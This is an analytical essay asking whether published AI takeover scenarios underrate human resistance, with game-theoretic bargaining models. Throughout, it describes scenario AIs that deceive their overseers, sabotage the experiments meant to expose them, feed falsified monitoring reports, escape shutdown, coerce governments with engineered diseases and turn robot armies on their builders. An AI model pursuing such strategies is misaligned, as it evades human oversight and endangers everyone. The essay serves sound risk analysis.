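# Do AI takeover scenarios underrate stubborn human and institutional resistance?

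## What counts as a takeover, and what counts as resistance?

An AI takeover happens when artificial intelligence systems with their own goals gain control that humans cannot reverse. None has occurred, so researchers study the risk largely through scenarios that trace, step by step, how an AI, or a few people using one, might come to control a country or the world. Each scenario includes a guess about how everyone else would respond. Soldiers might fire or refuse to, workers might strike, and governments might negotiate. In some scenarios, people give in once resistance looks hopeless. If people are more stubborn than that, such scenarios may overstate the danger or misidentify where it lies.

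Under this definition, a takeover must be lasting, so an AI that causes enormous damage or holds a city for a month has not taken over. Neither have occupiers whom the inhabitants drive out after ten years, even if their control looked complete in year three. Resistance can therefore succeed late, unless the attacker has already killed the resisters or removed every means of recovery.

### A misaligned AI or a human usurper

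A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the case for worrying about such systems in six premises:

1. People become able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them.
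3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and do great harm (Carlsmith's yardstick is a trillion dollars of damage).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

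Human resistance is most relevant to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment, when people may know that something has gone badly wrong and can still act. Carlsmith stresses that a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize or keep power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, counts both this and takeover by AIs among the worst catastrophes the company can foresee. It says Anthropic or its employees could be among those who attempt such a power grab. Its tests of legitimacy are whether the power was gained through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still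 check it, and whether its holders act openly.

The two threats can overlap, because a human coup that relies on AI could become an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about small groups seizing power, argues that a human plotter would have to trust AI systems to carry out the seizure and could hardly use other humans to keep them in check, so misaligned systems could easily take power for themselves. Even so, the two threats need separate treatment. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a 2026 essay on AI and political power, argues that anyone who confuses an AI that serves a dictator with an AI that is the dictator will struggle to see which safeguards would help.

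Usurpers have always needed helpers. Anthropic's examples are soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and citizens who comply. It calls the need for them a "natural check", because a power grab becomes difficult or impossible when enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the helpers' work. Anthropic's partial answer is to train Claude to refuse as well, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. AI refusal is a much weaker safeguard against a misaligned AI, because the system that ought to refuse is the one seizing control. At most, one can hope that other AI systems decline to join it.

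People may also find it harder to notice that there is anything to refuse in an AI takeover than in a coup. A colonel ordered to arrest members of parliament knows what he is taking part in, but an engineer who approves a misaligned system's request for more computing power may see a routine ticket. The winners would also need different things afterwards. A dictator usually wants a working country to rule, with taxpayers and workers. A misaligned AI needs people until it has another way to get their work done, and may not need them after that.

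### Resistance by individuals and by institutions

Resistance is any refusal, obstruction or fighting that makes seizing or holding power harder. Military planners often use a narrower definition. *Resistance Operating Concept (ROC)* (Fiala, Smith and Löfberg, 2020) advises countries that fear invasion to organise a resistance before they need one. It defines resistance as a nation's "organized, whole-of-society effort", violent or nonviolent, under a legally established government, to win back territory from a foreign occupier (quoted in Modern War Institute's *On Resistance*). Much of that definition fits AI badly. A president who uses AI to cancel elections is not a foreign occupier, and a misaligned AI might control a country's computers and factories without occupying territory in the usual sense. The broader definition also covers refusals that prevent a seizure of power.

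Individuals resist by fighting, sabotaging equipment, striking, leaking plans, or doing their jobs slowly and badly. Among institutions, a court can declare an order void, a legislature can withhold money, an army's commanders can keep its units in barracks, and a company can cut off a customer's access to its data centres. Resistance doesn't always take courage. A rule that requires two signatures will delay a plotter even if neither signatory suspects a plot. But routine can also help the plotter, because an official who processes every correctly completed form will process the plotter's forms too.

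### Resolve and capacity

Resolve is the willingness to keep enduring hardship and losses rather than give in. Capacity is the means to resist, including weapons, food, money, communications, legal powers and knowledge of what is going on. The two are easy to confuse because an observer sees only the result. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by the Harvard scholar Joshua Kertzer, describes resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and adds that nobody can observe it directly or easily work out another side's breaking point. A scenario writer who states when a population will give up is making an estimate that intelligence services struggle to make about real adversaries.

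The Vietnam War is the standard warning against underestimating resistance. The US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, said in 1962 that every quantitative measure showed the United States winning, and in 1967 General William Westmoreland judged that North Vietnam could no longer sustain its casualties. About a year later, North Vietnam launched the Tet Offensive, its largest of the war. Ho Chi Minh, the North's president, had said that he could lose ten men for every one he killed and still win. *National Will to Fight* (McNerney, Connable and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army, drew on fifteen short case studies, including Vietnam, and concluded that military capabilities and casualties reliably predict the result of a war only when the two sides' will is about equal. Fifteen cases are few, and it is easy to credit a side with strong will once you know that it held out. The safer,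 narrower lesson from Vietnam is that American leaders drew conclusions about resolve from measurements of capacity.

RAND's study (2018) treats effectiveness as a product of capability and will. Taken literally, this means a group achieves nothing if it lacks either one, as with a population that would never surrender but has lost all means of acting, or a well-equipped army that will not fight. The study also grades a government's will by how it responds to bad news. Strong will persists whatever the prospects, conditional will erodes slowly as the odds worsen or the sacrifices mount, and weak will gives way quickly. Expecting people to give in once resistance looks hopeless therefore assumes that their will is conditional at best. However, the study covers only governments at war and leaves out most insurgents and militias, who may keep fighting after their government has stopped.

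### Coercion and brute force

How much resolve matters depends on what the attacker needs from the people under attack. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An attacker using brute force overcomes the victim's strength and takes what it wants, while one using coercion threatens harm so that the victim chooses to hand it over. In Schelling's account, Genghis Khan began with brute force, exterminating the peoples he defeated, and later learned to coerce them by marching captives ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill their own relatives first.

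Coercion works only if the victim knows what the attacker wants and believes both that refusing will bring the threatened harm and that complying will prevent it. Someone who expects to die either way has no reason to obey. The victim must also lose less by complying than by being punished, so the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. Where these conditions hold, an attacker may hardly need to use violence. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, which Schelling attributes to the Danes submitting to the threat of violence.

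Brute force has a different limit. Schelling writes that it "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A strong man can knock another unconscious, but to make him walk to jail, he needs a hold that hurts until the prisoner complies. An attacker can kill or expel people and destroy things without the victims' help, but running a power station with its existing staff requires their cooperation.

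Resolve alone can defeat coercion, because if nobody yields to a threat, the attacker gains only the chance to carry it out. Against brute force, resolve helps only by getting people to use the capacity they have to resist. Deception is a separate route to power (a route is any one way a takeover or power grab could succeed). Resolve may never matter against deception, because people cooperate without knowing what they are helping to do.

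One act can be coercion for some people and brute force for others. The bombing of London in 1940 threatened Londoners with pain, and Churchill worried that they might panic. A few casualties were not going to change his government's decisions, but the bombs hindered it in practice by disrupting transport and keeping people from work. If an AI's threats frightened the staff of a data centre into going home, it would have coerced the staff but used brute force against the state, by depriving it of their labour. These concepts are easy to misapply. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, says that the doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has for years applied them in ways that range from "problematic to simply wrong".

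### When giving in looks sensible

The claim that people stop resisting when the odds turn against them usually rests on expected value, the average payoff of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a town values its present freedom at 100 points. If it submits to an attacker, it keeps 30. If it resists, it has a 20% chance of keeping all 100 and an 80% chance of ending up with 10. The expected value of resisting is

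0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 10 = 28,

slightly less than 30, so a town that cared only about this average would submit. It would fight if its chance of winning rose above about 22%. It would also fight, at the original odds, if submission left it with 20 points instead of 30. And if submission were worth no more than defeat, any chance of winning at all would make resistance the better choice. Long odds are therefore not enough to make surrender sensible. The attacker has to leave people something worth surrendering for, and they have to believe it.

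Real people may also value things the example leaves out, such as honour, revenge or loyalty to those already fighting. For an attacker who reasons in the same way, resistance lowers the chance of success or increases what it would lose by trying.

### Capitulation and collapse

Resistance can end through collapse or through capitulation, which is a decision to stop by people who could still resist. *Strategic Surrender* (Amrine, 1958) reviews a book of the same name by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND, who studied how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. Kecskemeti described surrender as an agreement to skip the last round of fighting, in which the loser gives up a "residual fighting capability". That capability had value even in May 1945, when Germany's last government gained time by surrendering readily to the British and Americans while its troops fought on against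 the Soviet army, and between two and a half and three million German soldiers and civilians escaped westward.

Collapse occurs when organised resistance breaks down without a central decision to stop. Soldiers run, units lose contact with headquarters, and officials stay at home. In the extreme case, nobody is left with the authority to surrender. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More About Strategic Surrender* quotes Kecskemeti on a nuclear attack so destructive that coordinated activity would largely cease, leaving the loser unable to offer surrender in the usual way.

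A scenario in which "humanity gives up" could describe either capitulation or collapse, which differ in how plausible they are and what might prevent them. Capitulation requires leaders who can commit their followers and who believe the attacker's promises, so stronger resolve or less credible promises would make it less likely. Collapse requires no agreement, and it can happen even to people with plenty of resolve if they lose touch with one another. Working radios and a clear chain of command might do more to prevent it than strengthening their resolve.

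Kecskemeti also thought that if a power could destroy its opponent's forces in a single first strike, the opponent might surrender without fighting. Amrine added that the weaker side's will to fight "might logically be absolutely nil". Some takeover scenarios make the same inference, with an AI in place of the nuclear-armed power.

### Three questions in one

Whether takeover scenarios underrate resistance is really three questions:

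- Do the scenarios leave resistance out?
- Where they include it, do they predict it wrongly?
- Would more resistance change the outcome?

All of these issues have come up in military modelling. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018), a companion RAND study of combat units, found a case of omission: most US military war games and simulations ignored the will to fight or represented it by minor stand-ins. Westmoreland's 1967 judgement of North Vietnam was a wrong prediction. When the RAND researchers added will to their own simulated battles, the results changed every time, sometimes significantly. But a changed result need not mean a different winner, and ground combat between human units is quite different from a contest with an AI.

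Whether a scenario discusses resistance, whether it underrates it, and whether that changes the outcome are separate questions. A scenario might reasonably ignore resistance if the attack is over before anyone could organise. Another might describe strikes and mutinies in detail and still have people surrender far too soon. Even a large error about people's resolve may not change the ending if the attacker relies on brute force and has enough of it, but a small error could change it if the plan depends on frightened people continuing to go to work. Resistance that would eventually fail can still prevent a takeover if an AI or a human plotter foresees the losses it would cause and decides the attempt isn't worth making.

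## What do takeover scenarios assume people will do?

In most published takeover scenarios, people have little to decide at the moment they lose control. In several, nobody has noticed that anything is wrong. In others, an attack kills most people before they can respond, or commanders give an order to an automated army that no longer obeys. Only a minority depend on whether someone chooses to surrender, and these are the most open to the criticism that they underrate stubbornness.

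None of the writers claims to know how events would go. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, calls his story his "worst nightmare" and says it isn't a prediction. AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues released in April 2025, compares guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The researcher Carl Shulman defended such stories in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, arguing that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be hard to sketch coherent ways it could happen. The stories are best read as samples of what could happen, so one in which a government surrenders is little evidence of how often governments would.

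The scenarios describe five ways for AI to gain power, usually in combination: deceiving people, killing them before they can resist, threatening them, buying allies, and taking over machines people already depend on.

### Deceiving people

In the darker of AI 2027's two endings, the "race" ending, people make their most important choice almost three years before the attack. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that its AI, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The summary of AI 2027 notes that the people deciding stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

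Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which wins the government's trust through ordinary lobbying. The writers chose not to give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything, and they think the plot would hold even if it were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. By 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humans, but people become more trusting with each week that passes without a betrayal.

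Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that something like this may be the most plausible story. He calls it "humans give the AIs everything they need". In his scenario, the AIs sabotage the experiments that would expose them, but they also cure diseases and help industry grow, and people congratulate themselves on having avoided misalignment. The AIs might strike once people get in their way, or might never need to. Shulman described a similar "Potemkin village" to Patel, in which AIs have taken over the computers that people use to monitor them, so people see only good reports.

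This route depends on people continuing to trust the AI and supply it with resources. A more stubborn institution could refuse, and two changed votes on OpenBrain's committee would have taken Agent-4 out of use. But the committee is deciding whether to believe a warning, not whether to fight a stronger enemy against hopeless odds.

A human usurper could use deception too. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines a chief executive who becomes the world's effective dictator while state institutions lose all real function. The story draws heavily on work about AI-enabled coups by the research group Forethought. One commenter on its LessWrong copy doubted that anyone could shift so much power without the losers noticing foul play. Kastner replied that the story's AI is superhuman at politics, but that is an assumption about the AI and doesn't settle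 how suspicious the losers would be.

### Killing people first

In the race ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to share power through a joint successor, which is running a vast robot economy by the time it attacks in mid-2030. It kills most people within hours using engineered diseases, then kills the survivors with drones. It makes no demands, so nobody can surrender, which makes the attack brute force rather than coercion in Schelling's terms.

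Greenblatt outlined a cruder version to 80,000 Hours. It might work for AIs that were no smarter than people, as long as they were faster and very well coordinated. They would first build enough industry to survive without human civilisation, then kill almost everyone. They would need robots for physical work, or some humans they had won over or enslaved. He thought it "non-obvious" how this would end, because people might realise AI was behind the deaths and start destroying robots, and the AIs might need a lot of military force to deal with the survivors.

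Clymer expects more resistance from survivors than most scenario writers do. His AI, U3, predicts that they will fight back, so it first starts a war between the US and China. It plants false intelligence in Washington and Beijing, then phones a US naval ship with a forged order to strike a Chinese base. The officer checks the authentication codes, which match, and approves the strike. The president is unwilling to admit the mistake to voters and persuades Congress to authorise a war. U3 aims for a nuclear exchange, but suspicious officials on both sides hold back. Even so, the two countries use up most of their long-range missiles within two weeks, and then the pandemic begins.

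If the weapons are as lethal as these stories assume, no human choice after the attack begins will decide the result, but that is a large assumption. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the race ending gives AI powers to only one side and that the extinction it describes is far from certain. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that humanity in this ending never learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so it has no trustworthy AI to defend itself with. The two disagree about people's capacity to resist, and neither discusses their resolve.

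### Threatening people

Threats work only if people decide to yield. Shulman thinks an AI might rely on them if it had to act early, before it had robots of its own. If governments discovered what it was doing and considered destroying its data centres, they might hesitate once it had shown that it could kill most of their citizens, as they would before attacking a nuclear power. Patel objected that governments ought to prefer losing most of their people to losing all their power, since the AI would obviously be bargaining in order to take over. Shulman replied that resisting would mean certain death now, while yielding would leave them a chance to catch up later or to benefit from the AI's promises, which might even be true. He regarded such threats as a "starting bargaining position" that wouldn't be enough to take over everything.

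Shulman also described a harsher version, in which the AI releases a slow-acting disease and gives the remedy only to those who submit. Everyone can see that people who surrender live and the rest die. He thought large numbers of people might then surrender themselves or their states. The AI could also threaten leaders one at a time, so that each feared dying that day.

An AI that only wants to be left alone needs people to hesitate to attack it, which takes far less fear than surrender. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagined several hundred million AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person, cooperating against humanity. Most of their servers would be in a few places that people could attack, so the AIs would need protected sites, which he called "AI headquarters". Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies,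 he expected people to hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. They might also be unsure how serious the threat was.

In Clymer's story, governments face Shulman's harsher version and respond differently. A fifth of the world's population is dead, and the toll is forecast to reach half within two weeks. The AI, U3, offers heads of state vaccines and disease-resistant crops if they surrender. Russia tests the samples and accepts. Some governments refuse on ideological grounds. Others refuse because they don't trust an AI that is killing their people, which is the reason one would expect from Schelling's conditions for coercion. The United States and China ignore the offer, fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and bombard U3's bases. They don't give in, but they lose because many of the bases are decoys and U3 can replace its weapons faster than they can replace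 theirs.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which a robotics company fears attack by governments, so it spreads deadly diseases and tries to trade its vaccine for its own safety. The negotiations fail, and almost everybody dies.

Shulman told Patel that a human threat of mutual destruction may deter an AI less than it would deter a government. An AI might not care how many of its copies were destroyed, as long as some survived with the means to rebuild industry. He admitted that this would take very advanced technology. Until an AI had that technology, it could still lose everything to people who were willing to die fighting.

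### Buying allies

A deal with a government requires even fewer people to agree. Shulman suggested that an AI could offer advanced technology to countries that were behind in the AI race, in return for workers, data centres and robot factories. Each government would know that if it refused, another might accept. Patel hoped that even Russia or China wouldn't be stupid enough to take such a deal. Shulman replied, "One might hope that," and pointed to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which a small force with better weapons formed the core of a coalition. The overwhelming majority of those who overthrew the Aztecs were local people with grievances against them, and the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which played Indian kingdoms off against one another. On this view, rival human factions could carry out much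 of an AI's takeover, each for its own reasons.

Private individuals could help too. In Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay, recruits rent servers and buy land for the AIs, and the authorities struggle to spot this property because humans officially own it. The AIs deceive or blackmail some recruits and win over others with a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Clymer's U3 recruits criminals and cult leaders, watches them constantly through cameras and microphones, and makes people disappear if they even quietly mention rebellion.

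The fullest account of governments choosing sides is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which Steven Veld wrote for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In this scenario, the White House orders an AI called Agent-4 shut down, but it has already escaped. Agent-4 contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, tells them that America wants to dominate the world, and offers its services. The United States threatens countries that host Agent-4 with trade restrictions and promises computing power and a safer AI to countries that accept inspections. America's closest allies agree. More than a dozen other countries, including Brazil, India and Russia, refuse and begin using Agent-4, cautiously at first.

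People's average stubbornness is therefore a poor guide to whether this route would work, because the AI may still get its factories if a hundred governments refuse and one accepts. The outcome depends on how much the least stubborn government resists and what the others do to it afterwards. In Clymer's scenario, Russia gets its vaccines and then loses much of its infrastructure to American and Chinese missiles.

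### Taking over machines that people depend on

Greenblatt's other main story is a "sudden robot coup". China and the United States each build a huge robot army and are very happy with it, but then both armies turn on them. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the AIs might not need to kill anyone then, because resistance would be pointless even if everybody tried it. Greenblatt answered only "Potentially." He also thought the coup might succeed while the robot army still looked weaker than the human one, if cyberattacks disrupted the response and the robots' off switches failed. In that case people would still have an army, so it is much less clear that fighting would be pointless.

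Shulman described the same moment to Patel from the commander's side, where you give an order to your largely automated military and it doesn't obey. The human choice that matters is the earlier decision to build such a force. He thought a country a year or two ahead of its rivals would have time to wait, but in a close race, fear of falling behind would push governments to take the risk.

The usurper might also be a company. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the police and the military will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company got far enough ahead, both might have to rely on its AI for everything. If that AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would resemble one staffed by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and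 use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. That leaves other people to decide whether to depend so heavily on one supplier and whether to check whom its AI obeys.

### Do the scenarios treat people as calculators?

Critics might say that the people in these scenarios give up once they calculate that their odds are bad. The table shows how much each scenario depends on people doing this.

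| Scenario | Main routes | What people do at the decisive moment | Do they choose whether to yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | Deception, allies, threats | Some help the AIs, and authorities hesitate to attack | Partly |
| Shulman to Patel, early attempt | Threats, allies | Hold back, trade or surrender | Yes |
| Shulman to Patel, late attempt | Machines | Give orders that robots ignore | No |
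| AI 2027, race ending | Deception, then killing | Vote to trust the AI, and later die without warning | No |
| Clymer | Killing, threats, allies | Some surrender, others fight and lose | Yes |
| Greenblatt to 80,000 Hours, false reports | Deception | Keep handing over resources | No |
| Greenblatt to 80,000 Hours, robot coup | Machines | Lose to armies they built | No |
| Cotra | Machines | Depend on one company's AI | No |
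| Veld, AI Futures Project | Allies, threats | Host the AI, or make a deal with it | Yes |

The charge of underrating resistance applies to scenarios in which AIs threaten people or buy their cooperation. Shulman's early attempt is the clearest case. He asks what a government would prefer, given what it knows, and gives little weight to hatred, pride or a refusal to be blackmailed. The charge applies less well to Clymer's scenario, where governments respond differently to the same offer. In Veld's scenario, the White House does weigh its options. Agent-4 and a Chinese ally threaten it with conventional and biological weapons, its own loyal AI recommends a settlement, and it agrees to let the hostile AIs have three-quarters of outer space while people keep the Earth. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario for the AI Futures Project, wondered whether the United States would have simply kept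 racing. But he took the plot seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, where human players make the decisions.

AI 2027 says that if the AIs turned on humanity, most humans wouldn't even resist. It attributes this to the AIs' thorough capture of political institutions rather than to people losing heart, and it offers no evidence for the claim. Captured institutions would make resistance harder to organise, but that doesn't show that most people wouldn't resist. The scenario's ending barely depends on the claim, because diseases kill people before they have a chance to resist.

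The other passage is Shulman's answer when Patel brought up the Taliban and the Viet Cong, who outlasted far better-armed opponents. He replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from easily suppressing an insurgency. He said an AI could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones and kill rebels as soon as they acted, so insurgency was "just not going to work". His argument is about the AI's capacity, so it would apply to even the bravest population. But he assumes the government has already surrendered, so the argument isn't evidence that governments would surrender.

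*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, instead criticizes such stories for letting raw intelligence dominate without having to be painstakingly turned into power in an unforgiving world. If this criticism is right, the stories are wrong about the AI more than about the people.

Takeover scenarios make strong assumptions about people, but mostly about what they do before the crisis. People trust a useful product, obey an order with the right codes, dismiss those who are worried, and fear a rival country more than a machine. These assumptions could be wrong too. In AI 2027, many people resist. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and most Americans later support negotiating with China, but none of this binds the committee or the president. The scenario's key assumption is that widespread resistance won't get the few people who could turn Agent-4 off to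 do so.

The AIs in these scenarios weigh their options more consistently than anyone else, and they often take human resistance into account. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps working within the political system. U3 starts a war because it expects the world to fight back. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. When the United States declines to escalate, Agent-4 and its ally offer a deal.

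## What follows if people respond by weighing costs and benefits?

An AI that offers a deal when it could attack is behaving as one of the main theories of war predicts. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. In his example, two people are dividing $100 and can fight for the whole sum if they can't agree on a split. Fighting costs each person $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning. It is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Political scientists use the term "bargaining range" for the deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

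If people weigh costs and benefits, scenario writers have a defensible reason to expect surrender. People who can see that they would probably lose a war should settle, and an AI that wants to avoid one should let them. But the same reasoning also implies that people should sometimes hold out, or even strike first.

### Bargaining with a stronger opponent

Let everything in dispute between an AI and humanity be worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p. War would cost the AI a and humans h, in the same units. On average, the AI expects p − a from fighting and humans expect 1 − p − h. A deal gives humans a share s and leaves the AI with 1 − s. The AI accepts if

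1 − s ≥ p − a,

and humans accept if

s ≥ 1 − p − h.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of winning (p = 0.8), and war would cost it 0.1 and humans 0.3. The AI expects 0.7 from war, so it will give up at most 0.3. Humans expect 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is worse than getting nothing. Both sides would therefore accept any human share s from 0 to 0.3. In one version of Fearon's model, the attacker makes a single demand, which the other side must either accept or fight. If the AI were the attacker, it would demand everything, and people would agree.

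Now suppose people refuse any share below 0.5. The AI would rather fight than give up half, so no deal is possible and war follows. But if the AI expected resistance to raise its costs to 0.35, it would expect only 0.45 from war, and a deal at 0.5 would become possible. The table adds two more cases.

| Case | Most the AI will give up | Least people will take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.3 | 0 | Deal between 0 and 0.3 |
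| People don't mind losses (h = 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 | Deal between 0.2 and 0.3 |
| People refuse less than half | 0.3 | 0.5 | War |
| Same refusal, and resistance raises the AI's costs to 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Deal between 0.5 and 0.55 |
| Same refusal, and resistance cuts the AI's odds to 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Deal between 0.5 and 0.55 |

The most the AI will concede depends on what people can do to it, and the least people will accept depends on their resolve. Stubbornness can win them a better deal, up to the most the AI will concede. If they hold out for more, stubbornness protects them only if it makes war more damaging to the AI or less likely to succeed, and only if the AI knows this in advance. Being able to hurt the AI isn't enough without resolve. If war would reduce the AI's payoff by 0.35 but people would accept any deal, the AI could still demand everything.

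At the original odds, even people who didn't mind losses at all would settle for a share of 0.2. They would refuse anything less than half only if fighting itself were worth 0.3 to them, whereas Fearon assumes that fighting always has a cost. That assumption may be wrong about people, many of whom turn down insulting offers in bargaining experiments even though refusing costs them money.

Accepting a deal may also mean accepting a takeover, since an AI that ends up with 70% of everything may well have lasting control. If so, refusing the deal lowers the chance of losing control from 100% to 80%, although the resulting war leaves people worse off on average. Someone who cares mainly about preventing a takeover might reasonably choose the war.

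### Making resolve believable

Suppose that war would cost the AI 0.35, but the AI can't tell whether people are stubborn and will refuse less than half, or compliant and will accept anything. If it offers half, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it demands everything, it gets 1 from compliant people and 0.45, its value for war, from stubborn ones. When it thinks the two equally likely, demanding everything is worth 0.725 on average, so it does that and runs a 50% risk of war. It would have to be about 91% sure that people were stubborn before it offered them half. Fearon proves more generally that an attacker who is unsure how much the other side minds fighting will demand enough to risk a war, unless war is very costly for the attacker.

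People can't solve this by announcing that they will never surrender. Timid people would have just as much reason to say so, so the attacker would learn nothing from the announcement. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

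A warning is more credible when it comes with a step that a bluffing side would be unwilling to take. States mobilise troops, sign alliances, or tie their leaders' political survival to keeping a promise. Such steps can also bring on the war they were meant to prevent. Fearon suggests that small nations and groups, such as the Finns and the Chechens, sometimes fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. But that reputation helps only if there is a later conflict or another potential attacker is watching, and a successful AI takeover might rule out both.

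Some resistance also depends on secrecy. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by explaining why it was stronger than it looked, but doing so could have spoiled its plan. Similarly, a secret plan for resisting an AI might work, but it couldn't deter an AI that didn't know about it.

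The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AIs and humans, and expects the two sides to disagree widely about who would win. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of military victory, there is no earlier war to learn from, and AIs may analyse evidence quite differently from people. He also expects humans to be overconfident. Many may assume that AIs can never be more than "docile slaves", and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. With the original costs, such people would demand at least 0.7, and an AI that knew its true odds would offer at most 0.3. They would fight because they misjudged the odds, even if they weren't unusually brave. A scenario in which everyone judges the odds correctly leaves out this kind of resistance, though such resistance might fade once an AI showed what it could do.

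Even a good account of what each side knows may not predict what that side will do. *War Is in the Error Term* argues, in reply to Fearon, that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The bargaining model can show when surrender would make sense, but it is poor at predicting whether a particular government would surrender.

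### Deals that a growing AI would not keep

Suppose an AI would win a war 30% of the time today but 80% of the time in a few years, and war at either date would reduce the AI's payoff by 0.1 and humans' by 0.3. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to humans and 0.2 to the AI, so both would prefer a permanent equal split. But once the AI was stronger, it could demand everything, and humans would have no better option than to agree. If humans foresee this, they may fight now, unless they would gain enough in the meantime to make waiting worthwhile.

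Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one of them would later have reason to break it. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. People who weigh costs and benefits may therefore resist earlier and more forcefully than people who hope for the best, if they can see their position getting worse. The committee in AI 2027 that votes to keep using Agent-4 seems to have failed to weigh the costs and benefits.

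Stubbornness could help here too. Fearon points out that the declining side would not need to attack early if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. But this commitment removes the need to attack early only if war would be costly enough for the AI. If war would cost the AI 0.1, people committed to fighting later could hold out for 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 they expect from fighting now. If resistance would cost the AI 0.35, they could hold out for 0.55, which is more than they expect from fighting now.

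Goldstein thinks commitment problems would be unusually severe with AI, because its capabilities may grow in sudden jumps and AIs may help improve their successors. Some deals would themselves shift power, since an AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker and one that humans allowed to improve itself would become stronger. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell (2006) argues that even disputes over things that seem impossible to divide are really commitment problems. On that view, humans and an AI could easily split the world's computing power, but neither could trust the other with its share.

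Goldstein thinks a war between people and AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe conspicuous limits that each expects the other to respect, such as sparing cities or not using nuclear weapons. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With those payoffs, holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. An AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, so people would have little reason to expect it to spare theirs. The prospect of unlimited war should make calculating people more willing to settle, but such a war would also make any failure to settle much worse.

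### Bargaining with an AI that is far stronger

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human power. Models like Fearon's, he writes, "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". The most an AI will give up, 1 − p + a, shrinks as its chance of winning (p) rises. It is 0.3 in the original case but only 0.02 if the AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would cost it 0.01. People would then have to accept almost nothing or insist on half and fight a war they would almost certainly lose.

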